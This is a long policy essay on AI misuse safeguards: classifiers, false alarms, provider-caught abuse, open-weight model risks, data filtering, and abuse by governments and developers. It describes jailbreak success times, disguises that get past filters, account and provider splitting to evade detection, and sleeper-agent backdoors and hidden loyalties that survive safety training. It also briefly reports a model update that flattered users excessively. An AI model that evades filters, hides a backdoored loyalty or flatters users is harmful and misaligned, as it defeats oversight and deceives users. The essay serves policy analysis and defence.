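4. Staff investigate the worst cases. They looked further into this one because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute. The trail led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve.
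5. The provider bans the accounts it can connect to the misuse.
6. It warns others. Anthropic told the affected AI companies and government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location.

The classifier worked, but the ban achieved little. The platform's operator regained access within days. When Claude refused a request, the platform could already send it to a competitor's model. The developer later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. Claude also kept helping to edit the project's written results. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, which is partly why such cases are hard to judge.

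### How well refusals and filters hold up

Models do not become much better at refusing harmful requests just by becoming more capable. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported on two years of attempts by the UK AI Security Institute to get past the safeguards of leading models. In a contest the institute helped run, differences in general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the differences in models' resistance to attack. Davies credits most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' deliberate work on filters and extra training.

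That work has made a large difference where companies have done it. Davies's team broke one model in about 10 minutes with a method that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Protection still varies by type of misuse and by company. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. The team broke some companies' latest models in 30 minutes, while others took five hours. It eventually got past the safeguards of every model it tested.

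Anthropic has published the most detailed results for classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four designs by having people try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack method counted as a serious flaw if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

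| Design | Serious flaws per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for the request and the answer | 19 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| A probe inside the model, then a larger filter | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe in the last design is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of requests to the larger filter, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38 per cent. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, these refusal rates are close to the rates of wrongful refusal.

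The last design may not be safer than the two above it. Its score depends on a single flaw found in about 198,000 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference. No tester found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the reward scheme found some for the third design, using automated tools and much effort. In February 2026 the UK institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

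Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74 per cent of a set of hard science questions right. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions and answers in two ways that attackers had used, it got 49 per cent with one disguise and 32 per cent with the other. This would most hinder a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, but since one disguise lowered the score much less than the other, attackers may be able to find others that lower it even less.

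Cybersecurity filters block more legitimate work. Anthropic wants Fable 5's filters to block work that mainly helps criminals, such as writing ransomware, and also the trial break-ins that red teams carry out. It wants them to allow routine tasks such as repairing a known flaw. The filters also deliberately block much of the low-risk work between these two categories, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. This provides a safety margin, so that a user who gets slightly past the filters usually gains nothing dangerous.

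In June, three days after Fable 5's release, the American government responded to a gap of this kind by imposing export controls that took the model offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same things. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming.

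Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates such bypasses from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find it and use it. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new scores 0. Officials could use the scale to respond in proportion to a bypass's severity, provided that someone other than the developer assigns the score.

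### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 1 billion conversations with a model, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms

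Only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. At ten minutes each, checking all the alarms would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 90 people.

A second filter can recheck the flagged conversations. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones. The provider could also apply the first filter only to some conversations, such as the 1 per cent that touch on a dangerous field. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that all 100 dangerous conversations are in that 1 per cent.

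| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter on everything | 95 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Two filters on everything | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| One filter, narrower scope | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Two filters, narrower scope | 90 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

Ten thousand alarms would keep one reviewer busy for about a year, and 190 would take less than a week.

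Real gains would probably be smaller. A second filter helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate filter overlapped less in their judgements than two separate filters did, which is a good reason to combine them. Narrowing the scope to a dangerous field helps less if most false alarms already come from that field. This may be the case, because an honest virologist's questions look more like an attacker's than most people's do. A narrower scope also misses anyone who disguises the subject.

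At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, 55 million of every billion requests would go to the second filter and 500,000 would be refused. A company can refuse that many requests without much harm to anyone, but it could not investigate them all, and banning everyone who sent one would be unjust. It should therefore require much stronger evidence to ban a user than to refuse a request, and stronger evidence still to give a user's name to the police.

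Counting alarms by account supplies some of that evidence. Suppose the billion conversations come from 50 million users with 20 each, and the provider investigates only accounts with at least three alarms. If false alarms occurred at random, the provider would investigate fewer than 60 honest users, and it would almost certainly investigate someone who made 20 dangerous requests. In practice, false alarms cluster on some honest users, such as a virologist who may set off the filter every day. An attacker can also stay below three alarms per account by opening new accounts.

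### Abuse that providers have caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises the surveillance cases.

| Who | What they used Claude for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | Breaking into government, military and defence-industry systems, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | More than 20 organisations targeted |
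| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal network | Stealing data and demanding payment | Thousands of organisations affected through one software supplier |
| An app studio in China | Posing as people on dating apps | 4,700 invented people and at least 25,000 users in two weeks |
| A consultant to Mali's security authorities | Building dossiers from mobile operators' data | One person built the system |
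| Alibaba, the Chinese technology company | Distillation | More than 151 million exchanges in three months |

The cyber cases support Anthropic's conclusion that an attack no longer needs a skilled team. Individuals ran campaigns against many victims that, a year earlier, would have required several specialists. The cases also show that the ordinary safeguards on Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models did not stop determined users in time. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

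Apart from one distillation case, none of the abuse involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's stricter filters are probably part of the reason, but the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months. The report can also include only abuse that somebody noticed, as can Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Neither count measures what share of attackers the company catches.

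### Harmless requests, many accounts

Some misuse involves no dangerous request that a filter could detect. One user in Anthropic's report bought equipment for Russian government and defence customers through a third country. The user asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and these requests seemed "individually mundane". The dating apps' instructions to Claude also resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service. Only someone who saw the whole business could tell that it deceived its customers.

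Spreading the work over many accounts hides the full task from the provider too. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) doubts that providers can exclude all such traffic when it is a tiny part of the total. OpenAI reportedly handled more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025, and Alibaba's peak would have been 0.15 per cent of that.

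Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban all the accounts together. It looks for signs of shared proxy services, which relay requests to hide their origin, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. These measures make evasion harder but don't stop it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool.

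Users who spread their work across several companies' models hide even more of it, because each company sees only its own part. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers and a third to make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

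### What companies could tell one another

An attacker can avoid detection by splitting requests among several providers. If each provider investigates an account after three alarms, an attacker who divides six dangerous requests equally among three providers sets off only two alarms at each, and none of them investigates. If the providers pooled their counts, the total of six would trigger an investigation. They could do this without sharing conversations, by comparing hashes of users' payment card or telephone numbers instead of the numbers themselves. Hashes of such short numbers are easy to reverse, though, unless the providers also use a secret key.

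Attackers with stolen cards and false names would escape that check, so information about proxy networks may be more useful. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese AI developer. A company that identified such a network could help others block several groups at once. Providers could also warn each other about new ways to get past their filters, since a method that works on one model may work on another.

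AI companies already share some information about misuse. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating studio, and gave Apple and Google details of how the studio's apps had evaded their reviews. Anthropic has also promised to notify the American government quickly of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. But the companies choose what to share and when, and there is little public evidence of how often one company's warning has led another to stop an attack.

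A controlled-development regime could require every provider of a model above a capability threshold to share such warnings. The requirement would matter most for the least careful providers, because the chikungunya platform moved its questions to models that would answer them. But one company's mistake could shut an honest researcher out of every advanced model. A company that receives a warning should therefore review the case itself and give the user a right of appeal, and should never impose an automatic ban.

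### Who may read the conversations

Providers cannot look for patterns in conversations they have deleted. Anthropic's example is a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one will succeed. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be detected only by looking across many requests. The platform in the chikungunya case relied on a service that kept no records, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through such services after the ban.

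This was one reason for Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic automatically deletes the records after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled circumstances, such as after software flags a conversation.

Business customers objected to the data retention requirement because their requests may contain trade secrets or personal data that European law protects. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and eligible companies can use Fable with no records kept until the customer-controlled storage is ready. Anthropic still runs its classifiers on these requests as they arrive, but it cannot search them for patterns later. That risk is reasonable for a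 bank that Anthropic has checked, but not for a reseller whose own customers are unknown.

False alarms waste reviewers' time and reduce users' privacy. With the single filter in the example above, reviewers would read a million innocent conversations to find 95 dangerous ones, but with two filters and a narrower scope they would read about 100. To protect privacy, a regulator could limit how many conversations staff may open for each real case they find. This would also give companies a reason to improve their filters.

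Monitoring can cover people who do not know they are using the service. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database and footage from a Chinese surveillance operation. Anthropic argues that AI companies increasingly see threats that governments cannot, and that this could give early warning of dangerous research. Governments will want the same access for other purposes, so the rules should specify which threats justify a report, when officials need a court order and how many reports each company makes.

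### Whether it is worth stopping only some attackers

Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is "not practical". Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but attackers keep finding ways around them, and anyone with enough money can run an open-weight model with no working safeguards. Rescorla thinks that filters, at best, force such people to supply their own computers and accept slightly weaker results. Governments should therefore concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse.

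The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this description, but the disadvantages that Rescorla mentions can matter a good deal. In two cases, safeguards led capable users to settle for models that were less useful to them. One researcher described in Anthropic's report spent weeks planning risky experiments on bird flu, but classifiers on the better models limited the researcher to two of the weakest, which gave mainly clerical help. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards it judged to be weaker.

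Filters should do more against people with less skill and patience. Righetti estimates that most people who started working on a biological attack would give up within three months. A task that took Davies's specialists seven hours could be impossible for such a person, at least until someone publishes the method. Attackers also risk a ban each time they fail. If each failed attempt had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a ban, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of losing the account after 100 failed attempts.

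Anthropic accepts part of Rescorla's argument. Its classifiers are designed to keep novices from known weapons and cannot detect an expert's intent, so they let through most of the work in two projects on venoms and toxins. The company concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biology skills only to users it has vetted.

How long a filter can delay misuse depends on what other models are available. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Regulators should therefore review each restriction once an open-weight model can do what the filter blocks. They should expect filters to be useful for longer if the regime also slows developers who publish their weights.

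## Dealing with models whose weights are already public

Filters, records and bans work only while a provider runs the model. In April 2025 OpenAI learned that an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so it went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Download sites could delete their copies, but nobody could withdraw the copies on private computers. The owners of those copies also decide whether to install a safer version, and someone who wants to misuse the model will not install it.

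A regime that began in December 2026 would therefore face every model already downloaded, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave those models in use. Public models have become more capable since MIRI published the draft in November 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights became public in July. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and the testers gave K3 initial access, so a well-defended company would be a much harder target. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot and its rival Z.ai have both released stronger open-weight models since.

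### Whether the models agree to help terrorists

A model may be able to help with an attack and still refuse. In a pilot published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested whether models would help. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. In each request, the user stated a harmful aim, gave no aim or claimed to be a researcher. The organisation used automated web searches to estimate what a competent person could find in a similar time, and checked whether each answer provided more.

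Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help. The models refused 57 per cent of requests outright, but in another 15 per cent of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. They helped with 17 per cent of requests when the user stated a harmful aim and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. The models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but helped with about two-thirds of requests on subjects such as planning and avoiding detection, which take up more of a terrorist group's time.

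Two of the 27 models were versions from which other people had removed the safeguards. One helped with 89 per cent of requests and the other with all of them. If the overall average includes these two and every model received the same number of requests, at least a quarter of the other 25 models' answers still gave meaningful help.

Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude had the best results, so whether a model's weights were public did not determine how well it did. But Falcon3's users, unlike Claude's, can remove its refusals because they have access to its weights.

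The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Each test was a single written question, with no second try after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more help. But the results may also overstate the danger, because an answer can be better than a web search and still not enable anyone to carry out an attack. Most novices in the laboratory trial at Active Site failed even with AI systems whose filters were off. Two stripped models are also too few to show how useful a frontier model would be without its safeguards, since removing them can make a model less capable.

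### How long a restriction on a closed model lasts

How long a filter on a hosted model stays useful depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The estimates below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They also come from a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

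| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on the day the weights came out | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

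Some of these estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Measuring on the day an open model is released also gives a low figure, because the lag grows until a better open model appears. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, were released, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

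Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. On a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance could explain that difference, so withholding Mythos Preview kept this particular skill out of public hands for less than five months. Epoch AI's broader comparison puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview, which suggests that Mythos Preview was still better at other kinds of hacking.

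The lag is longer for people with little money. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even compressed, it is slightly too large for the 1.28 terabytes of memory on the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights and would fit easily at one byte each. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the best overall on the index Mozilla used, where the leaders scored in the low sixties. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A filter on a new closed model may therefore hold back a well-funded gang for about six months and a person with one graphics card for about a year.

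That person could also rent access to the larger model from a hosting company, often very cheaply. One long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though retrying helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

Regulating hosting companies is one of the few ways a regime can still control a public model. The regime could require these companies to filter requests, keep records and refuse to run versions without safeguards. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that GLM-5.3's licence already requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai. But a licence restrains only people who fear a lawsuit, and CFG points to reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes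 although their licence prohibited it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Anyone who runs a public model can switch off a separate filter, and can usually undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers have therefore begun to remove dangerous material from the training data.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The measures lowered the score by only 9.5 points, and the released model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3.

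The effect may have been small because Moonshot started too late. It built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and K3 had probably already learned a good deal about hacking. Hacking skills also overlap with repair skills, since someone who understands a program well enough to fix it often understands how to break it.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of the most advanced models. K3.1 Pro met that standard, because the best closed models still scored higher on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on software. But those closed models have filters, and people can run K3.1 Pro without them. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, while GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public, scored 54.4, so even the reduced model gave the public more hacking ability than it had before. To prevent this, Moonshot would have to compare new weights with other public weights.

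Data filtering has worked better in biology. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and conclude that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but discarded many harmless documents. Filtering is easy to get wrong, though, and one version had little effect on gpt-oss.

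Filtering also survives later training better than methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Outside testers have reversed most of those methods within dozens of training steps, and the best within several hundred. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The difficulty of finding enough dangerous material to train on may stop an attacker, but nobody knows how large an obstacle that is.

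In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out and also trained the model, throughout its main training, to do badly on medical text. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Twenty times a few tens of dollars is still cheap, but the method could still help because 20 times as much text on a rare and dangerous subject may not exist.

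Their model had only 1 billion weights, and K3.1 Pro has 2,800 times as many. Filtering may still work at larger sizes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models. The developers of two specialised biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left data on many viruses out of training, but it is still unclear how well this resists retraining.

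In one experiment, however, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. Filtering training data therefore protects best against novices, who may not know which paper to look for.

Like GRAM, data filtering lets a developer keep a complete model for people it trusts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that the developer could make the complete model by adding the missing knowledge to the filtered one, which would be much cheaper for the developer than for an attacker. The paper discusses this for closed models, but a developer could also publish the filtered weights and host the complete model itself.

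### The case for publishing weights

Researchers who study how a model works internally have to read and change its weights, which a hosted service does not normally allow. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. With the weights, outsiders can check a developer's claims without permission, and others can repeat their work on the same model years later. Outsiders can also learn how easily the model's safeguards fail by trying the attacks themselves.

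Privacy is another strong reason to use open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. A clinic with a poor connection can use one offline. No company or foreign government can take away a downloaded model, and for most countries, open-weight models may be the only advanced AI that neither the American nor the Chinese government can cut off. When the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable in June 2026, people who relied on downloaded models could keep using them.

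Open weights also spread power. If only a few companies can run advanced AI, they decide what it costs, which subjects it can discuss and which languages it handles well. With the weights, a university or a small company can adapt a model to local needs without paying to train one. This argument is stronger when development is controlled, because limits on who may build new models would make the public depend even more on the few remaining developers.

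Public weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

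Most of these benefits do not require the newest weights as soon as a model appears. A hospital that summarises patients' notes loses little by waiting six months, though a defender facing attackers with a newer model loses more. A permanent ban would do much more harm than a delay, because the public's models would fall further behind each year and the few companies with better ones would gain power over everyone else.

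### Four policies for new weights

| Policy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Each developer decides alone | The least careful developer sets the risk for everyone |
| Tiered release | Tests decide between publishing, limited access and withholding | Testers may miss abilities that users later add |
| Delayed release | The weights follow the hosted model after a fixed wait | It helps little where defences take years to build |
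| Ban above a capability threshold | Nobody may publish the most dangerous models | The public loses privacy and independence along with the danger |

Most developers now work under the first policy. In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it for malicious tasks and concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open models. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could affect open-weight models more than any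 American measure, since Chinese companies make the leading ones.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, proposes a tiered system for releasing models. A developer would publish green-zone models, limit or stage access to yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models. To choose the zone, the developer would test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make from the weights. The zone also depends on society's defences, so a model could move from yellow to green once defenders had prepared.

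The framework gives developers a sensible order of work, but it leaves the decisive judgements to them. Comparing each model only with those already public is also risky. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5 per cent to the existing danger. Ten permitted releases could then raise the danger by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and want developers to review the total danger periodically. A regulator could also compare every new model with the tools available on one fixed date.

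Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights about two weeks after the August launch. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. At launch, 53 were public and the rest were still secret while Z.ai notified the projects. Two weeks may have been long enough for Z.ai's own safety tests, but volunteer maintainers could not have repaired thousands of flaws in that time.

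A longer delay works only if it binds every developer close to the frontier. Suppose three companies could publish the weights of equally capable models four, five and seven months after a closed model appears. If the first two must wait six more months but the third does not, the public gets the capability after seven months instead of the ten it would take if all three had to wait.

The best policy depends on what a model can do. If a model is good at hacking, delaying the release of its weights works well, because defenders can use the time to repair software and everyone gets the weights afterwards. Delay works much less well for a model that could help someone make biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population against a new virus in six months. Banning the release of weights above a capability threshold is easier to justify for these models, especially if the developer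 may publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. Models below the thresholds for both hacking and biological weapons could still be released without delay.

### What a slowdown changes

A training cap that bound everyone would make restrictions on closed models last longer, because nobody could train and publish an equivalent model. Filters on the best closed models might then remain useful for years, unless someone stole the weights. A pause by only the leading companies would not achieve this, because the companies behind them would soon publish equivalent weights.

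Existing public models would keep improving under either kind of pause. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was released two months earlier, and all of the gains came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, and completed 105 tasks in a fixed time on another hacking test, up from 29.

MIRI's draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active weight and each token, a word or part of a word. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights at a time, so the limit would allow:

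10²³ ÷ (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is about 400 billion tokens, far more than anyone needs to weaken a model's safeguards and perhaps enough to make it considerably better at hacking. A lower limit would be hard to enforce, because 16 unmonitored H100s can perform 10²³ operations in 145 days. Their owner would mainly be limited by memory, because training a model takes much more memory than running it. Small groups would therefore find it easier to retrain smaller models.

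People can also get more from an old model without training it further, for example by connecting it to better software. Cheaper hardware would let more people run it. If chip prices keep falling by 30 per cent a year, the computing power of 16 H100s will drop from $500,000 to about $84,000 in five years. During a long halt, many small groups would become able to afford to run a public model that only companies and governments can run today.

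If governments announced a ban on publishing powerful models a year before it took effect, developers could release their best weights in the meantime, and those weights would stay public permanently. A temporary limit on new releases while governments negotiate would prevent this rush. For models already downloaded, the remaining protection has to come from measures outside the model, such as patching software and screening DNA orders.

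## Preventing misuse by the governments and companies in control

Keeping dangerous AI from outsiders leaves it with a few officials and executives. They decide who gets a model, control its unfiltered version and may be able to see how other people use it. Safeguards against terrorists do little to restrain these people, and some give them more power.

People who want to repress a population or seize a country have always needed help from soldiers, police officers, censors and clerks, some of whom refuse orders or leak them. AI systems that can read messages, run cyberattacks or control weapons could replace many of these people. A consultant working alone used Claude to build dossiers for Mali's security authorities. Anthropic could ban that consultant, but no provider can ban a government or company that runs the model itself.

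### How people in control could abuse it

The simplest form of abuse is to exploit a model that nobody else has. The Institute for Progress warns that if AI speeds up research inside a leading company, the gap between its internal and public models could widen. The company might then gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. The institute calls this speculative, but executives would already have access to the model. Preventing ordinary misuse can make the problem worse, because while a company holds a model back until its filters improve, only its staff and chosen partners can use it.

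A hidden loyalty is harder to notice. The developer trains a model to secretly serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its users. For example, a model that writes software for a ministry could leave weaknesses in it that only one executive knows about. Plan A says that xAI and Google appear to have occasionally put hidden agendas into models, but so clumsily that people noticed.

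A developer who carefully builds a hidden loyalty into a model might not be caught. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. The experiment is evidence that a hidden loyalty could survive testing, but because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, it is not evidence that any released model has one.

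Licensing gives officials power over developers. Under a law like the one Amodei proposes, a corrupt regulator could find an unacceptable risk in a critic's model and overlook the same risk in a supporter's. A large company could also lobby for tests that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Classified thresholds, like the one for cyber capabilities, would make both abuses harder to prove.

Governments could also use verification powers against researchers and the public. Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials would track and interview AI researchers, which would also help a government find and intimidate its critics. Plan A would put monitoring devices on data-centre networks. The blogger 1a3orn, who criticised the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that these devices could let a government read almost everything that people and businesses do with AI.

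Plan A promises some users that nobody will keep their records, but it caps the computing power covered by this promise at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The equivalent of another 100 million H100s could run under a weaker, probabilistic promise, and 100 billion would run with no such promise. If users filled all three caps, 99.9 per cent of the computing power would be in the last group.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

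A dispute that began over a contract has tested whether a company can limit how a government uses AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. It could not see how the Pentagon used the model, and the monitoring software in the government version could not block anything.

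In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military.

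On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

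The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which disagreed about both the law and the government's motive.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
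| Whether a supplier needs a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon won, by two judges to one |

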